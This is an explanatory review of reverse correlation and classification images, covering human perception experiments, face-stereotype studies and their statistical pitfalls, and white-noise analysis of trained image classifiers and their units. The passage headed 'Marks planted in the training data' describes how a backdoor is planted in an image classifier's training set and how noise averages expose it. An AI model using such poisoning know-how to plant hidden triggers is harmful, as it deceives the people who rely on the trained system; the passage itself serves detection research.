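An experimenter can measure an observer's internal noise by showing the same noise images twice and counting how often the answers match. If the two possible answers are equally common, an observer without internal noise gives the same answer every time, and one who ignores the images does so half of the time. When α² = 0.5, the answers match 67 per cent of the time.

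Under the linear model, the differences n̄₁₂ − n̄₁₁ and n̄₂₂ − n̄₂₁ should be the same image apart from scale. They were not in Ahumada's hearing experiments, where listeners weighted frequencies differently when the tone was present. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada rejected the linear model for the vernier task too, even with weights fitted to each observer separately. They tested position uncertainty as one alternative. An observer who is unsure where the lines are may check several places and go by the best match. The classification image then blends templates from several positions, so it shows roughly which part of the picture matters but not the template itself.

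### A letter that was never there

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed people white noise that contained no signal and had them look for the letter S. The observers firmly believed that they saw one. Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch (2017), in *Visualising mental representations*, describe the experiment as 20,000 trials with pictures of 50 by 50 pixels. The average of the pictures in which observers reported an S looked like an S. In a second experiment, observers saw a smile on a face, and the smile also appeared in the average.

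The S must have come from the observers, because white noise averages to plain grey unless someone selects from it. The selected pictures hardly looked like an S, just as a neuron's filter is not visible in the single noise images that make the neuron fire. Expectation therefore strongly influenced what people reported, and a slight resemblance in the noise was enough to decide their response.

The experiment had few trials for an image of 2,500 pixels, only eight per pixel. Even if the observer had no internal noise and said yes half of the time, the angle between the classification image and the template would be about 24 degrees, and internal noise increases this error.

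The experiment is weaker evidence about what the observers saw. An observer who decided to say yes whenever the upper left looked dark would also produce a pattern in the average. A classification image describes the rule behind the answers, which may come from perception or from a deliberate strategy. The observers also knew which letter to look for, so we can't conclude that they would have seen an S without being told to look for one.

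### Object detectors made from noise

*Acquiring Visual Classifiers from Human Imagination* (Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues, 2014) turned such averages into working object detectors. Computer vision systems often describe a picture by a list of *features*, such as the direction of edges in each region, instead of by its pixels. The researchers drew 100,000 random feature lists from a Gaussian distribution and converted each into a picture with approximately those features. Online workers judged whether each picture showed a car. The researchers averaged the feature lists of the pictures the workers accepted and converted the average into a picture, which shows a car-like shape with a darker road below and a lighter sky above.

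This average can serve as a filter for the features of a new photograph. The higher its output, the more likely the photograph is to contain a car. Vondrick and colleagues made detectors for cars, people, bottles, televisions and fire hydrants in this way and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2011, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured *average precision*, which is 100 per cent if all photographs with the object rank above all those without it. Chance level, the score of a random ranking, is about equal to the proportion of photographs that contain the object. The detectors scored significantly above chance without any training on photographs.

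They may still have depended on photographs, because one of the two sets of features came from a convolutional network, and such networks normally learn their features from labelled photographs. The human answers supplied only the weight of each feature.

Vondrick and colleagues also combined the averages with real examples. They trained a car classifier on one collection of photographs and required its weights to stay within a certain angle of the average from noise. The constraint improved the classifier's performance on a different collection, probably because photographs in one collection share accidental features, such as typical backgrounds, that the people judging noise had never seen.

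Vondrick and colleagues also compared workers in India with workers in the United States. The average for a sports ball was red in India and brown or orange in the United States. They connect the red with cricket, and the brown and orange with American football and basketball. This explanation is plausible, but two averages of noisy answers will always differ somewhat, and it is easy to think of a reason for a difference after seeing it.

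### Faces and stereotypes

Social psychologists use classification images to study how people imagine faces. In the most common procedure, developed by Ron Dotsch and colleagues, each trial shows the same blurred *base face* twice, once with a noise pattern added and once with the pattern subtracted. Participants choose the face that better fits a description, such as "trustworthy". The average of the chosen patterns, added to the base face, is the participant's classification image.

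Participants usually complete only 300 to 1,000 trials, partly because the noise consists of overlapping patches of stripes with 4,092 adjustable values, whereas a 512 by 512 picture has 262,144 pixels. As with subspace reverse correlation, the resulting image can only show patterns that these patches can form. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* estimates that a base face also reduces the number of trials, from thousands to several hundred. However, a 2012 study of emotional expressions that added white noise to a base face still used 12,000 trials per participant.

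In the best-known study, published in 2008, Dotsch and colleagues asked Dutch participants to choose the more Moroccan-looking face. They divided the participants into three groups according to a test of implicit prejudice and made an average image for each group. Other people rated the images from more prejudiced groups as more criminal and less trustworthy, although the original task had never mentioned crime. A later study by Dotsch and Todorov found that the image of a dominant face had strong contrast around its outline, while the image of a submissive face almost blended into the background, a difference few researchers would have thought to test.

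Researchers often use the method because it captures associations people cannot or will not report, according to *Investigating overlap in findings produced by reverse correlation versus self report*. It is less clear whether the resulting image shows what people have in mind, and Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch acknowledge that its interpretation is uncertain. Under the linear observer model, the image shows the weights that separate one choice from the other. It should therefore exaggerate whatever distinguishes a "Moroccan" face from the base face, like a caricature, even if the participant imagines Moroccan faces quite accurately.

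### Why chance differences look significant

The Moroccan study has a *two-phase design*. Some participants produce images, the researchers average these within each group, and new participants rate the averages. The usual statistical test treats the raters as a random sample but the averaged images as fixed. A significant result therefore means that other raters would probably see the same difference between these images, but not that new groups of producers would create images with the same difference.

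For example, suppose that two groups of 25 people imagine a face in the same way, and that ratings of their individual images have a standard deviation of 1 point. If each group's averaged image receives the average of these ratings, the difference between the two group images will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/25), or about 0.28 points. If 100 raters judge both images, and their individual rating differences also have a standard deviation of 1 point, a mean difference of 0.2 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The test will therefore give a false positive about 51 per cent of the time. With 400 raters, this rises to about 73 per cent, because more raters measure the chance difference between the images more precisely.

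Cone and colleagues (2020) showed in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* that the two-phase procedure increases the risk of false positives. *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) reports their estimate that this problem may affect about 66 per cent of past research. Many findings from the affected studies may still be correct.

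Cone and colleagues recommend having raters judge each participant's image separately, so that the analysis can account for how much images vary within a group. However, single-participant images are much noisier than group averages.

### Measuring the signal in an image

A classification image made from a base face looks like a face even if the participant answered at random. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, therefore introduced a score called infoVal. It uses the length |c| of the average chosen noise pattern, before anyone adds it to the base face. Consistent choices have something in common and give a long average, while random choices mostly cancel. The researchers simulate 10,000 participants who choose at random from the same pictures, and calculate

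infoVal = (|c| − m) / (1.4826·D)

where m is the median of the simulated lengths and D is their median distance from m. For a bell curve, 1.4826·D equals the standard deviation. A score above 1.96 counts as evidence of signal. The principle is the same as comparing an STA with those from shifted spike trains.

Unfortunately, the computer code did not match the formula. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that it left out the factor 1.4826 and added up absolute pixel values instead of computing the usual length. The missing factor caused most of the error. They repeated a simulation in which participants choose the brighter of two pictures 1,000 times but answer some trials at random:

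| Random answers | Images above 1.96, original code | Images above 1.96, corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97% | 88% |
| 75% | 55% | 30% |
| 100% | 4% | 0.6% |

The corrected score gives fewer false positives but misses more weak signals. Ron Dotsch, who maintains the software that most of these studies use, accepted the correction.

The error also affects results from real participants. In a task about male and female faces, Brinkman and colleagues reported a mean score of 3.9 for 62 students in a laboratory and 2.9 for 89 people online. Restoring the missing factor lowers these means to about 2.63 and 1.96, so the online mean is almost exactly at the threshold. The score is still useful, because participants with high scores produced more similar images when they repeated the task a few days later, and other people found their images easier to recognise as male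 or female.

InfoVal makes individual images easier to work with, but it does not solve the problem of the two-phase design. It tests whether one person's answers were random, and a comparison of groups must also account for differences between people. A high score also does not show that the participant followed the instructions, since the simulated participants scored well by choosing the brighter picture.

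More trials would give clearer images, but only if participants keep paying attention. In 2024, Schmitz and colleagues introduced a brief version that shows 12 or 20 noisy faces at once instead of two. If an observer without internal noise picks the best of 12 independent patterns, the chosen pattern's component along the template averages 1.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 when the choice is between a pattern and its negative. The same precision should then take about a quarter as many trials. In two experiments on "Chinese-looking" faces, raters found the resulting images at least as good as those from the traditional method when the number of trials, the time or the number of faces was the same. Such checks of reliability and validity are rare in this field, according to *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* (Kevane and Koopmann-Holm, 2021).

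### Current practice in hearing

The method began with sounds, but researchers long used it mainly for vision, as *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* points out. *FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025) presents a free toolbox that runs listening experiments and computes an *auditory classification image*. This is usually a grid with one weight for each frequency band at each moment, much like the spectrogram filters for auditory neurons.

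In one of the ready-made experiments, listeners decide whether they hear "aba" or "ada" in noise. In another, they tell apart French phrases that sound the same but divide into words differently, such as *c'est l'amie* ("it's the friend") and *c'est la mie* ("it's the crumb"). The toolbox can also replace the human listener with a computer model and analyse the model's responses in the same way.

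The software saves the noise from every trial, or the random seed needed to recreate it, because the analysis averages the exact noise that was played. Ordinary software for listening experiments often generates noise during the experiment without storing it.

Osses and colleagues support several ways of estimating the weights. The simplest is a weighted sum of the noise, as in Ahumada's method. Another is logistic regression, which models the probability of an answer as an S-shaped function of the weighted sum. Adding a penalty that favours simpler sets of weights to the regression helps when there are few trials. These alternatives matter because the theorem behind simple averaging does not apply directly to a spectrogram. The energy in a frequency band is never negative, so it does not follow a bell curve even when the sound wave does.

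Osses and colleagues test their toolbox by replicating Ahumada's 1975 tone-detection experiment. In the original experiment, energy at the tone's frequency made listeners more likely to report the tone, while energy at neighbouring frequencies or just before the tone made them less likely to report it. Such experiments have often taken thousands of trials per listener, and one aim of the toolbox is to reduce that number.

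## White noise fed to trained image classifiers

Computing a classification image requires only a response to each noisy picture, so a trained network can replace the human observer. The network does not tire and can complete a million trials in minutes. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, applied the method directly to classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and photographs. These networks are now far out of date, but most of the difficulties with the method are unrelated to their age.

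### A million pictures of noise

Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. The network labelled 99.2 per cent of the test digits correctly. Borji and Lin then gave it one million pictures of white noise. The network had no label for "none of these", so it assigned each picture to one of the ten digits. They averaged the pictures that received the same label to produce one map per digit.

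The network labelled most of the noise images as 8. The maps for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. When Borji and Lin fed the maps back into the network, it labelled nine of them correctly and the map for 8 as a 2. Keeping only the noise images that the network had labelled with high confidence made little difference to the maps.

Borji and Lin also tried adding noise to a real signal, as experiments with people usually do. They trained networks to tell 1 from 7 or 5 from 6, mixed the digits with noise, and used Ahumada's formula to compute the classification image from about ten million trials. The classification image became fainter as the share of noise increased, but kept roughly the same shape even when the pictures no longer contained a digit.

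### One label for most of the noise

Borji and Lin suggest that 8 was so common because it shares a lot of structure with other digits. This may be part of the reason, but many classifiers give noise one label more often than any other. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested three networks trained on photographs. When the added noise was strong enough, two of them, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, labelled practically every picture "bottle". The most common label usually differed between networks and types of distortion, and it did not simply match how often each category occurred in the training data. The frequency of 8 may therefore be an accident of one network. Training the same network several times from different random starting weights would show whether 8 is always the most common label.

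A favourite label also has a poor map. Let p₀ be the share of the noise that the network labels 0, let m₀ be the average of those pictures, and so on for the other digits. If we measure brightness as a deviation from the mean, all the noise together averages to zero, apart from sampling error:

p₀m₀ + p₁m₁ + … + p₉m₉ = 0

If p₈ is close to 1, m₈ must be close to zero. m₈ is then a faint negative of the average of the other nine maps, each weighted by its share.

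Suppose for simplicity that the only possible labels are "3" and "8", and that the noise has unit variance. The network applies a single linear filter of length 1 and labels a picture "3" if the output exceeds 3.0, and "8" otherwise. About 1,350 of the million pictures are then labelled "3". Their filter outputs are all above 3.0, so their average, the map for "3", has a component of 3.28 along the filter, compared with a sampling error of 0.76 over all 784 pixels. This puts the map within about 13 degrees of the filter's direction. The map for "8" averages almost a million pictures, but its component along the filter is only 0.0044, compared with a sampling error of 0.028. That map is therefore almost pure noise, which may be why the real network mislabelled its own map for "8".

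The opposite problem occurs when a network never assigns a particular label. Borji and Lin also tested a network without convolution and a *recurrent network*, which processes a picture in steps. Neither labelled any noise picture as a 1, so there were no pictures to average for that digit.

### The maps as templates

To measure how much information the maps contain, Borji and Lin used them to classify the test digits. They multiplied each digit by each map, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the label of the map with the highest sum. They did the same with maps from *logistic regression*, a linear classifier with one weight per pixel for each digit. In its normal form, logistic regression labelled 92.46 per cent of the test digits correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from random guessing.

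| Templates | What it takes to compute them | Test digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | The network's labels for noise | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | The classifier's labels for noise | 47.6% |
| Mean training images | Labelled training images | 63.1% |
| Weights of logistic regression | Access to the weights | 83.8% |

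The convolutional network classifies digits better than logistic regression does, and only its maps look like digits. But its maps work much worse as templates than those from logistic regression, so a map's resemblance to a digit is a poor guide to how well it separates digits.

The theorem explains why maps from logistic regression can be useful without being recognisable. The classifier computes ten filter outputs and picks the largest. Under Gaussian noise, the average of the noise images given a label is a combination of the ten filters, with that label's filter counted positively and the others negatively. A filter that separates 3 from 8 needs large weights on the left side, where an 8 has ink and a 3 does not, but it doesn't need to reproduce the strokes that the two digits share. For the convolutional network, the map is only a linear summary of how the network labels noise, and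 the network may respond quite differently to digits.

The scores also depend on a crude matching rule, because sums of products favour templates with large values. For example, if the templates for two-pixel pictures are A = (3, 3) and B = (1, 0), a picture identical to B scores 3 with A and only 1 with B, so it gets the wrong label. Choosing the nearest template avoids this mistake, and with mean training images as templates it raises accuracy on MNIST test digits from 63.1 to about 82 per cent. The noise averages probably have the same problem, since those for rare labels are much larger in magnitude than those for common ones. The scores of 25.8 and 47.6 per cent may therefore understate how much information the maps contain.

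A classification image should predict the observer's answers, right or wrong, so accuracy is also not quite the right measure. Vondrick and colleagues make this point in *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), where they aim for a function that makes the same mistakes as the observer. The distinction hardly matters for the test digits, because the network is wrong on only 0.8 per cent of them, so the maps must agree with its answers between 25.0 and 26.6 per cent of the time. Testing how well the maps predict the network's labels for new noise would be more informative.

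Borji and Lin repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The noise averages classified 23.71 per cent of the test photographs correctly, and the mean training images 28.69 per cent. The gap is much smaller than for digits, mainly because the mean images classify photographs so poorly. A cat can be anywhere in a photograph, in any pose and colour, so no single template fits it well.

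### Do networks extract features as people do?

Of the four classifiers trained on MNIST, only the convolutional network had maps that resembled digits. Borji and Lin suggest that such networks may extract features in the same way as the human visual system, but the evidence for this is thin.

The network's structure offers a simpler explanation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image and merges neighbouring positions, so adjacent pixels tend to affect its output in similar ways, and its maps should be smooth. Logistic regression learns each pixel's weight separately, so neighbouring weights can have opposite signs. People recognise smooth shapes more easily than speckled ones, which is why experimenters often smooth the classification images of human observers. Smoothing the maps from logistic regression by the same amount would test this explanation.

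The maps for CIFAR-10 also came from a convolutional network, but they did not resemble the classes. Borji and Lin attribute this to the photographs being less well aligned than the digits. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that the resemblance found for digits depends on the data set and therefore can't show how convolutional networks extract features in general.

Borji and Lin offer a second parallel with biology. They mixed digits with noise in different proportions, and the network's accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, as it does for human observers. When they raised the constants that the final layer adds to its outputs, in proportion to that layer's activity for one digit, the network gave that digit's label at a lower proportion of signal. They compare this with an experiment in which electrically stimulating face-selective neurons made monkeys more likely to report a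 face. But almost any classifier that fails on pure noise and succeeds on clean pictures will have an accuracy curve that rises and then levels off. Adding to one label's score also makes that label more common in any classifier, however it works inside.

Direct comparisons have found large differences. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* gave people and networks the same task with photographs and measured the percentage of correct answers:

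| | No noise | Noise of width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% |
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% |

A level of noise that barely affected people roughly halved the accuracy of the best network. These are old networks, but *What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025) reviews many later comparisons and reaches a similar conclusion. Changing a few pixels or the background often fools a network but not a person. Conversely, cutting a photograph into patches and shuffling them disrupts human recognition, but a network may still label the photograph correctly. The review concludes that networks learn relatively low-level cues that work very well for photographs from the internet but are ineffective for many other pictures. Both sources make the inference from one set of maps hard to defend, although neither tested digits and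 so neither directly refutes Borji and Lin.

### Noise is unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to the experiment is that white noise is an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything the network was trained on. In an MNIST picture, most pixels are black and the bright ones form connected strokes, whereas in white noise, bright and dark pixels are scattered everywhere. Training adjusts the network only to label digits correctly, so how it labels noise is a by-product. A linear summary that fits the network's responses to one kind of input may not fit its responses to another, as with neurons that respond differently to noise and to natural scenes.

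Another of Borji and Lin's experiments bears on this objection. They mixed each map with other pictures and counted how often the network gave the mixture the map's label. They did the same with the mean training images:

| Share of the map or mean image in the mixture | Noise with map | Digit with map | Noise with mean image | Digit with mean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
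| 50% | 20.7% | 10.2% | 84.2% | 28.0% |
| 80% | 66.6% | 21.4% | 100% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 74.3% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |

This is better evidence than resemblance, because it shows that adding the pattern changes the network's answer. But in an equal mixture, the map doubled the rate for noise and had almost no effect on digits. Part of this difference is expected, since the map has to outweigh the digit's evidence for its own label. Mean training images also had less effect on digits than on noise, but they still changed the answer far more often than the maps did. The maps therefore capture something about the network's answers to noise but only a little about its answers to digits. Borji and Lin present the mixtures as a way to attack a classifier, but the attack is weak, since the map has to make up four fifths of the picture before a fifth of the digits get the chosen label.

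Noise is not off-distribution for a network trained on it. *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* re-examines a method that adds pictures of pure noise to classes with few training examples. The network rescales these pictures separately from the photographs, presumably because the two have such different statistics.

In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of the training images with a random brightness with probability p, but kept the correct labels. People can hardly recognise the images at p = 0.75, but networks with three hidden layers trained on them labelled 80 to 90 per cent of clean MNIST digits correctly. Accuracy fell to chance only as p approached 1. When the test images were noisy too, accuracy was highest if the training images had about the same amount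 of noise. A network trained on clean digits, like Borji and Lin's, is therefore less accurate on noisy digits than one trained on similarly noisy digits.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also derived what such a network computes when p is close to 1 and its layers are very wide. Let x be a test picture with d pixels, x̄ᵢ the mean clean training image of class i, and x̄ the mean of all clean training images. With n training images per class, the score for class i is approximately

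constant + A·√(n/d)·ξᵢ + B·(1 − p)·n·[x·(x̄ᵢ − x̄)]/d

where A and B are the same for every class and ξᵢ is a random number left over from the noise. The last term is highest for the class whose mean image the test picture matches best. The activation function, the number of layers and the type of noise affect only the constants.

If the training images were pure noise, they would be interchangeable by symmetry, and nothing could connect a label to a particular kind of picture. When a small trace of the original images remains, its first-order effect on the scores can come only through the class averages. The term containing the mean images grows in proportion to the number of training images, n, and the random term in proportion to √n, so a hundred times as many images make the signal ten times as strong relative to the background. Averaging in reverse correlation strengthens the signal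 relative to noise at the same rate.

For a network of this kind, the scores are linear in x, with filters x̄ᵢ − x̄, so reverse correlation with Gaussian noise should recover blends of these filters. The maps would look like digits, because the mean training images do, and would describe how the network labels clean digits. This doesn't help explain a network trained on clean images, and retraining that network on noise would produce a different network with a different rule.

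### Noise built from the training images

Borji and Lin's own remedy was to put some structure into the noise. They followed a procedure that Greene and colleagues had developed for experiments with people:

1. Approximate each of the 60,000 training digits by a weighted sum of 960 striped patches (Gabor functions, as in the model of simple cells), in three sizes, at four angles and in two phases.
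2. Find the combinations of weights that vary most across the digits. The first 250 of these accounted for 96.1 per cent of the variance.
3. Choose a random value for each of the 250 combinations, within the range found in real digits, and add up the patches.

The resulting pictures are random but contain faint strokes. Borji and Lin used a million of them to obtain maps that looked more like the classes than the white-noise maps did. Used as templates, the new maps classified 35.5 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 25.8 per cent for the white-noise maps. They scored 41.21 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. On CIFAR-10, the clearer maps were again no better as templates, and the score fell from 23.71 to 21.67 per cent.

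They also generated noise with an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress a picture into a few numbers and reconstruct it. They trained it on the digits for only two passes through the data, so that reconstructing pictures from random numbers produced faint, incomplete digits. About a hundred of these pictures were enough to produce recognisable maps, compared with around ten thousand pictures of white noise.

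The drawback is that the structure in the pictures comes from the training data, not from the classifier under study. If an autoencoder produced perfect digits, the average of all the pictures that a classifier labels 3 would look like a typical 3 for any accurate classifier, whatever features it used. Even a classifier that used only a few well-chosen pixels would have a map with complete strokes, since the other pixels of a stroke tend to be bright at the same time. Faint digits have the same effect to a smaller degree. Fewer pictures are needed partly because they already contain much of the pattern that appears in the average.

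Whitening corrects for correlations between pixels if the noise is elliptically symmetric. Borji and Lin give the formula but don't mention applying it to the structured noise. A simple control would be to show the same pictures to several classifiers, because any difference between the maps must then come from the classifiers or from chance. Features that appear in all the maps could still come from the pictures.

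Classifiers can still favour some labels when the noise is structured. In a million such pictures, the Fashion-MNIST network labelled 484,047 as bags, 216,121 as pullovers, 203 as sneakers and 3 as sandals. The map for sandals is the average of only three pictures. By the rule of thumb of 100 spikes per stimulus dimension, the 250 combinations would require 25,000 pictures labelled as sandals, and collecting them at this rate would take more than eight billion trials.

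### A thousand classes

The same difficulty was much worse with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin tested seven networks pretrained on it, using a million structured noise pictures made from CIFAR-10. The pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels, although the networks had learned from photographs of 224 by 224. Borji and Lin chose the small size to save computation and acknowledge that noise of the right size would be better.

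| Network | Accuracy of its maps as templates | Labels that never came up |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 0.180% | 564 |
| ResNet101 | 0.152% | 539 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.118% | 998 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.104% | 999 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.102% | 999 |
| MnasNet | 0.082% | 922 |
| VGG-19 | 0.074% | 994 |

Random guessing would classify about 50 of the 50,000 test photographs correctly (0.1 per cent), give or take 7. The maps from ResNet152 classified 90 correctly and those from ResNet101 classified 76, which is better than chance but far too few to be useful. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet assigned all million pictures to a single class. One template cannot distinguish between classes, so their scores show only that the method failed on these networks.

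Borji and Lin expect better results from more samples, and more pictures would help the ResNets. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so by the same rule of thumb each class needs 15 million noise pictures, and a thousand classes need 15 billion if the network divides them evenly. ResNet152 took two and a quarter minutes to process a million small pictures on one graphics processor. If the time increases in proportion to the number of pixels, the full experiment would take about three years on that machine. Faster hardware and many processors would make this feasible, but they would not help if a network gives nearly all the noise the same label.

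Using the score for each class instead of the final label would avoid the empty classes. A classifier computes a score for every class on every picture, so each noise picture could contribute to all thousand class maps, weighted by its score for that class. Borji and Lin used only the labels so that their method would also work on systems that output nothing else. Mixing noise with real pictures, as in the experiments with 1 and 7, also produces a wider range of labels, but it requires suitable pictures.

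### What an average leaves out

An average gives only one template per class, but a network can recognise several versions of the same digit. For example, some people write a 1 slanted and others write it upright. The average for 1 would blend the two into a blurred fan and would not show whether the network detects two separate strokes or one thick one. Spike-triggered covariance could in principle distinguish these cases, but Borji and Lin leave it to later work. By the rule of thumb, the method would need about 78,400 noise pictures per label for MNIST, so a million pictures are enough for any label that the network gives to at least 8 per cent of them.

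This limitation does not explain the low scores on MNIST. Logistic regression also has only one linear template per digit, plus a constant, and it labels over 92 per cent of the test digits correctly. Good linear templates for digits therefore exist, but averaging the convolutional network's responses to noise did not produce them. The choice of noise, the uneven labels and the matching rule are more likely causes than the restriction to an average.

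### Marks planted in the training data

Classification images were more successful at revealing a planted *backdoor*. Someone who controls part of a training set can add a small mark to some pictures of one class and label them as another. The trained network classifies clean pictures normally but gives the wrong label when the mark is present. Borji and Lin trained three networks on data altered in this way, two on digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs. Within each training set, the mark was always in the same corner. The noise averages had strong weights at the mark's position. Apart from this, the averages for the digit networks resembled those from networks trained on clean data.

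White noise helps reveal a backdoor because it is unlike the training data. Ordinary pictures never trigger the backdoor, which makes it hard to notice, and the corners of a clean digit are always black. White noise varies every pixel, including those that ordinary digits leave unused. It doesn't have to reproduce the whole mark, because if a partial match makes the wrong label slightly more likely, the average over many pictures will show it. A single template also represents a mark well when its position is fixed.

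Borji and Lin compared the maps with the average gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each pixel of the real training images. The gradient also showed the mark, but less clearly. Computing it requires access to the inside of the network, while their method needs only the labels.

The test was easy, however, because the marks were visible, high in contrast and always in the same place, and the researchers knew where to look. If a mark could appear anywhere in the picture, its effect would spread over the whole map and might disappear in the sampling error. Borji and Lin also don't report how often an untampered network's map has an equally suspicious bright spot. Someone inspecting a network without a clean one for comparison would need to know that before relying on the map.

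## Single units in artificial networks

A single unit is easier to analyse than a whole classifier. Anyone with a copy of the network can also compare the unit's weights with what reverse correlation recovers, a check that physiologists never have with a neuron.

### Filters that match the weights

Borji and Lin fed a million random patterns to their digit and CIFAR-10 networks and computed the STA of individual convolutional units. They report that, in both networks, the STAs exactly match the trained weights.

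A first-layer unit multiplies a small patch of the picture by its filter, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, usually *ReLU*, another name for the half-wave rectifier. The unit is therefore a linear-nonlinear model, and the theorem guarantees that its STA under Gaussian white noise points along its weights, apart from sampling error. The STA does not recover the overall size of the filter. For a 5 by 5 filter with zero bias, a million noise patches leave an angle of only about 0.4 degrees between the STA and the weights, too small to see in a picture. This match confirms that the noise and the code worked, but it adds no information about the network beyond the weights.

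The weights that Borji and Lin display for comparison all come from the first layer. Deeper layers would be a real test, but the comparison would be hard to make there. A second-layer unit in the digit network receives input from 14 by 14 pixels, so its STA has 196 values. The unit has 500 weights, which apply to the outputs of 20 first-layer filters rather than to pixels, so the STA can't reproduce them.

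Some deeper units may have no useful STA. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a unit in the second layer of AlexNet. Two of its inputs come from striped first-layer filters with opposite preferences for light and dark. When Fu passed a square and its photographic negative through these two inputs alone, the results were almost identical. If the two filters are w and −w, their rectified outputs add up to |w·x|, so the STA is zero, as for a complex cell.

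In the CIFAR-10 network, Borji and Lin replaced ReLU with *tanh*, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, because some filters had come out "dead" with ReLU. A unit with a strongly negative bias may never respond to noise, which leaves nothing to average. Since tanh rises everywhere, the constant in the theorem is never zero and every first-layer filter gets an STA. (Positive and negative outputs can cancel, so one has to divide by the number of stimuli instead of the sum of the outputs.)

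Replacing ReLU with tanh is harmless in the first layer but can change what deeper units compute. The outputs of two opposite filters add up to |w·x| with ReLU but to zero with tanh, so a unit that responded to both contrasts by summing them no longer responds to either. Borji and Lin do not say whether they retrained the network after the change. If they didn't, their STAs for the deeper layers describe units that the original network does not have.

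### Where bars stop working

Fu's University of Washington thesis examines how far into a network the bar stimuli used by physiologists remain useful. It covers AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, all trained on photographs. ResNet18 has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers.

Each unit received 33,984 black or white bars, which varied in length, width, angle and position. Fu kept the bars that produced more than half of the unit's maximum response, redrew each as a white bar on black, weighted it by the response and summed the results. This resembles an STA from sparse noise, except that it discards weak responses and ignores whether each bar was black or white. The map therefore shows where a unit is sensitive, but doesn't identify the features it responds to.

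For comparison, Fu made reference maps from natural images. Fu first found the 100 patches, out of 50,000 photographs, that activated the unit most. *Guided backpropagation* then traced the response back to the pixels, keeping only positive contributions at each layer. A second method, occlusion, covered small squares of the same patches with random noise and recorded how much the response changed. The two reference maps agreed almost perfectly in AlexNet. A third method started from the ten best patches and changed their pixels step by step to raise the response further.

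Fu compared the bar maps with the guided-backpropagation maps in three ways:

- **Correlation between pixels.** This turned out to be too generous. Most pixels are near zero in both maps, which produces a positive correlation even if the sensitive regions lie in different places.
- **Overlap.** Each map is cut off at half its maximum, and the area that the two regions share is divided by the area they cover together.
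- **Position of the centre.** Fu fitted a smooth hill to each map and correlated the coordinates of the two peaks across units.

Fu left out AlexNet's first layer, where receptive fields are only 11 pixels wide. In the second layer, the horizontal positions of the centres had a correlation of 0.81 for excitatory regions and 0.56 for suppressive ones. The correlation fell quickly from the third layer on. The overlap also peaked in the second layer and then declined. VGG16 showed a similar decline. In ResNet18, the agreement rose and fell from layer to layer, and the overlap peaked in the sixth layer. Fu suspects that ResNet18's shortcut connections caused this pattern but could not establish the cause.

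The correlation falls partly because nearly all the reference maps in AlexNet's deeper layers are centred, and when the true positions vary so little, even small errors greatly weaken the correlation. But the centres of the bar maps are scattered much more widely than those of the reference maps, so the bar maps do misplace many receptive fields.

Bars map these units poorly, most likely because they activate them too weakly. In AlexNet, the best black or white bar usually produced less than half of the average response to the ten best photograph patches, and no unit responded more to a bar than to its best patch. Colour explains some cases. One third-layer unit responds to a magenta spot near the centre, and mapping it with black and white bars placed its receptive field on the wrong side, while coloured bars gave the correct position. Over all units, though, coloured bars hardly improved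 the agreement, and a unit's sensitivity to colour did not predict how well bars could map it.

Gratings produced worse maps than bars. Fu tried 113,280 gratings, each a circular patch of stripes, and the maps came out as large overlapping circles because each grating added its whole outline to the sum. Subspace reverse correlation should have less of this problem because it sums the stripes themselves, which tend to cancel wherever they do not affect the response.

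These results concern bars, so they don't show that Gaussian noise would fail at the same layer. The reference maps are also only approximate. Both main methods start from the patches that activate a unit most, so they could agree and still miss a region that matters only in other pictures.

### A simulated cell with known parts

In *Revealing Fine Structures of the Retinal Receptive Field by Deep-Learning Networks*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to predict a cell's responses to white noise and asked whether the network's filters match the parts of the cell. This can be checked with a simulated cell because its parts are known.

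The simulated ganglion cell has four *subunits*, which stand for the bipolar cells that feed it. Each subunit looks at 2 by 2 pixels of an 8 by 8 picture and rectifies its output. The cell adds up the four outputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Yan and colleagues generated 600,000 training examples and varied the number of filters in the network:

| Filters in the network | What the network learned |
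|---|---|
| 1 | A filter like the STA, covering the whole receptive field |
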